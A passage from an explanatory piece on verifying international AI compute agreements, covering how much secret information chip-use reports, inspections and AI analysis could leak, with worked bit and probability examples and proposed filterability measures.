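bits. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so one answer a month carries at most 1 bit. If A reports its chip use every hour to the nearest percent, each report has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, and A sends 720 of them in 30 days.

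| What A reports | Most information in 30 days | What B might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A complied, once | 1 bit | Little else |
| Average chip use for the month, to the nearest percent | 7 bits | Whether A has spare computing |
| Daily chip use, to the nearest 10% | 104 bits | When large jobs start and stop |
| Hourly chip use, to the nearest percent | 4,800 bits | Length of experiments, breakdowns, working hours |

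These are upper limits. Chip use at three o'clock is usually close to chip use at two, so real hourly reports contain less information. If B is already 99% sure that A will comply, a monthly answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. The limits also don't measure how much a secret matters, since a single bit could reveal whether A's air force is preparing an operation.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor in protected hardware that gives inspectors only true-or-false answers about private files, so 1,000 questions could reveal up to 1,000 bits of information. One version of the system also sends requests to outside AI models when a question needs more complex reasoning. If those requests contained private information, the company running the outside model could learn more than the inspector.

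Daley warns that even narrow reports become more revealing when a rival combines them with power readings, satellite images, hiring data and scientific publications. The combination might expose, for instance, a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a state could mobilise its computing in a crisis.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will release a major new model within three months. B then sees three signs that are each more common before a release than at other times.

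| Sign | How often it appears before a release | How often at other times | B's estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reports show a long burst of use, then a sudden drop | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| A's company advertises many jobs in customer support | 60% | 20% | 57% |
| Satellites show new cooling equipment at a data centre | 50% | 25% | 73% |

B gets each new estimate by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two percentages. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the first sign multiplies them by four to give 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. This works only if the signs are independent, which they may not be. Without the hourly reports, B would have reached only 40%. The reports were honest, and nobody at A's company said anything about a release.

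A could send figures less often, round them more, or delay them. A monthly average might be enough to show that a large share of the chips was doing undeclared work, and it would hide the daily pattern. But a training run that lasts 29 days could finish before the report arrived. Daley says that a regime that catches a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. On-site equipment that sends only alarms would avoid the delay, and B would receive detailed figures only for disputed periods.

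### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology can help inspectors learn more about compliance, but it may also reveal unrelated information. Vaynman made this argument about arms control in general in 2021, and identified three questions to ask about a new technology: whether a state can use it to monitor a rival from outside without permission, whether the state can show its rival what the technology collects, and whether the technology helps the rival hide things.

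Using satellite pictures to check an agreement exposes nothing new, because satellites already photograph other countries. Better satellite spying can make an agreement easier, because each side can check the other without visits. Drones that stay outside a country are similar, but hosts are much less willing to accept drones as part of an inspection, because they can't easily confirm where a drone has pointed its sensors. A fixed camera is easier to accept because both sides can agree on its view and resolution.

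Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. AI can search satellite images quickly, but it can also make unexpected mistakes, and a state can fool it with decoys or fake images. The bigger problem is that the inspected state can't tell what its rival might learn by using AI to analyze an apparently harmless detail. The rival could reassure the inspected state by revealing how its AI works, but that would expose its own secrets.

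In August 2026, Daley described how these problems could make one another worse. A state fears what its rival might infer, so it restricts the data it provides. The rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. Better AI analysis can restore some of that certainty, but it also makes it harder to limit what the rival can infer, so the state judges every request by the worst that could follow. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's own government use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the state's original fear.

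Whether the loop takes hold depends on which effect of AI is stronger. In the simplified trade-off example, inspections had to detect cheating at least one time in five, but they exposed the state to a loss of 1.6 for an agreement worth only 1. Suppose better AI lets inspectors reach the same detection rate with access that previously caught cheating only one time in ten. The loss would fall to 0.4. If AI also doubles the harm the rival can do with what it learns, the loss is 0.8, and the state can accept the agreement. If AI triples the harm, the loss is 1.2, and the state refuses the agreement even though inspections need much less access than before.

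Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means separating the compliance finding from everything else. A technical body would state in advance what each method could reveal and to what kind of adversary. It would test how much information leaks through repeated questions or in combination with other data, and limit how long inspectors keep what they collect. The inspected state would get evidence of how inspectors had handled its information.

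Checking what B's inspectors did with A's data means monitoring B. If the inspectors analyse the data on B's own computers, A will want to see those computers, and B may refuse for the same reasons that A restricts access to its own. Analysing the data at A's site or in a neutral centre would avoid part of this problem. B would then have to trust a machine it didn't fully control, but both sides could examine the machine before using it.

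Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The work shows that engineers can test for leakage, at least in small cases. Daley cautions that it doesn't establish that leakage can be filtered out across a whole regime facing a hostile state.

A common way to measure leakage is to ask analysts to guess a secret with and without the reports. If they guess correctly with probability $P_0$ without the reports and $P_1$ with them, the leakage in bits is

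$$L=\log_2\frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

Suppose A will finish a training run in one of four equally likely months. Analysts who know nothing more will guess the right month 25% of the time. If one report raises this to 40%, it leaks 0.68 bits. If six reports raise it to 80%, they leak 1.68 of the 2 bits needed to identify the month with certainty. Testing only the first report would have missed most of the leak.

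Such a test measures only what today's analysts can do, and B could learn more from stored reports in five years. Some secrets, such as the date of an old training run, will be worthless by then, but others, such as the location of a military hall, may still matter. A limit on storage helps only with the copies that A can check, and no agreement can erase what B's intelligence services remember from the reports they have read.

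Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it. He also wants experts from several fields to test possible ways of cheating, using agreed assumptions and publishing the margin of error, before governments settle their positions. Politicians would still decide how much risk to accept. But an opponent who claimed that A could hide a training run would have to say how large the run could be, how long it could stay hidden and how likely it was to be detected. An official who called a sensor too dangerous would also have to show what it could reveal.
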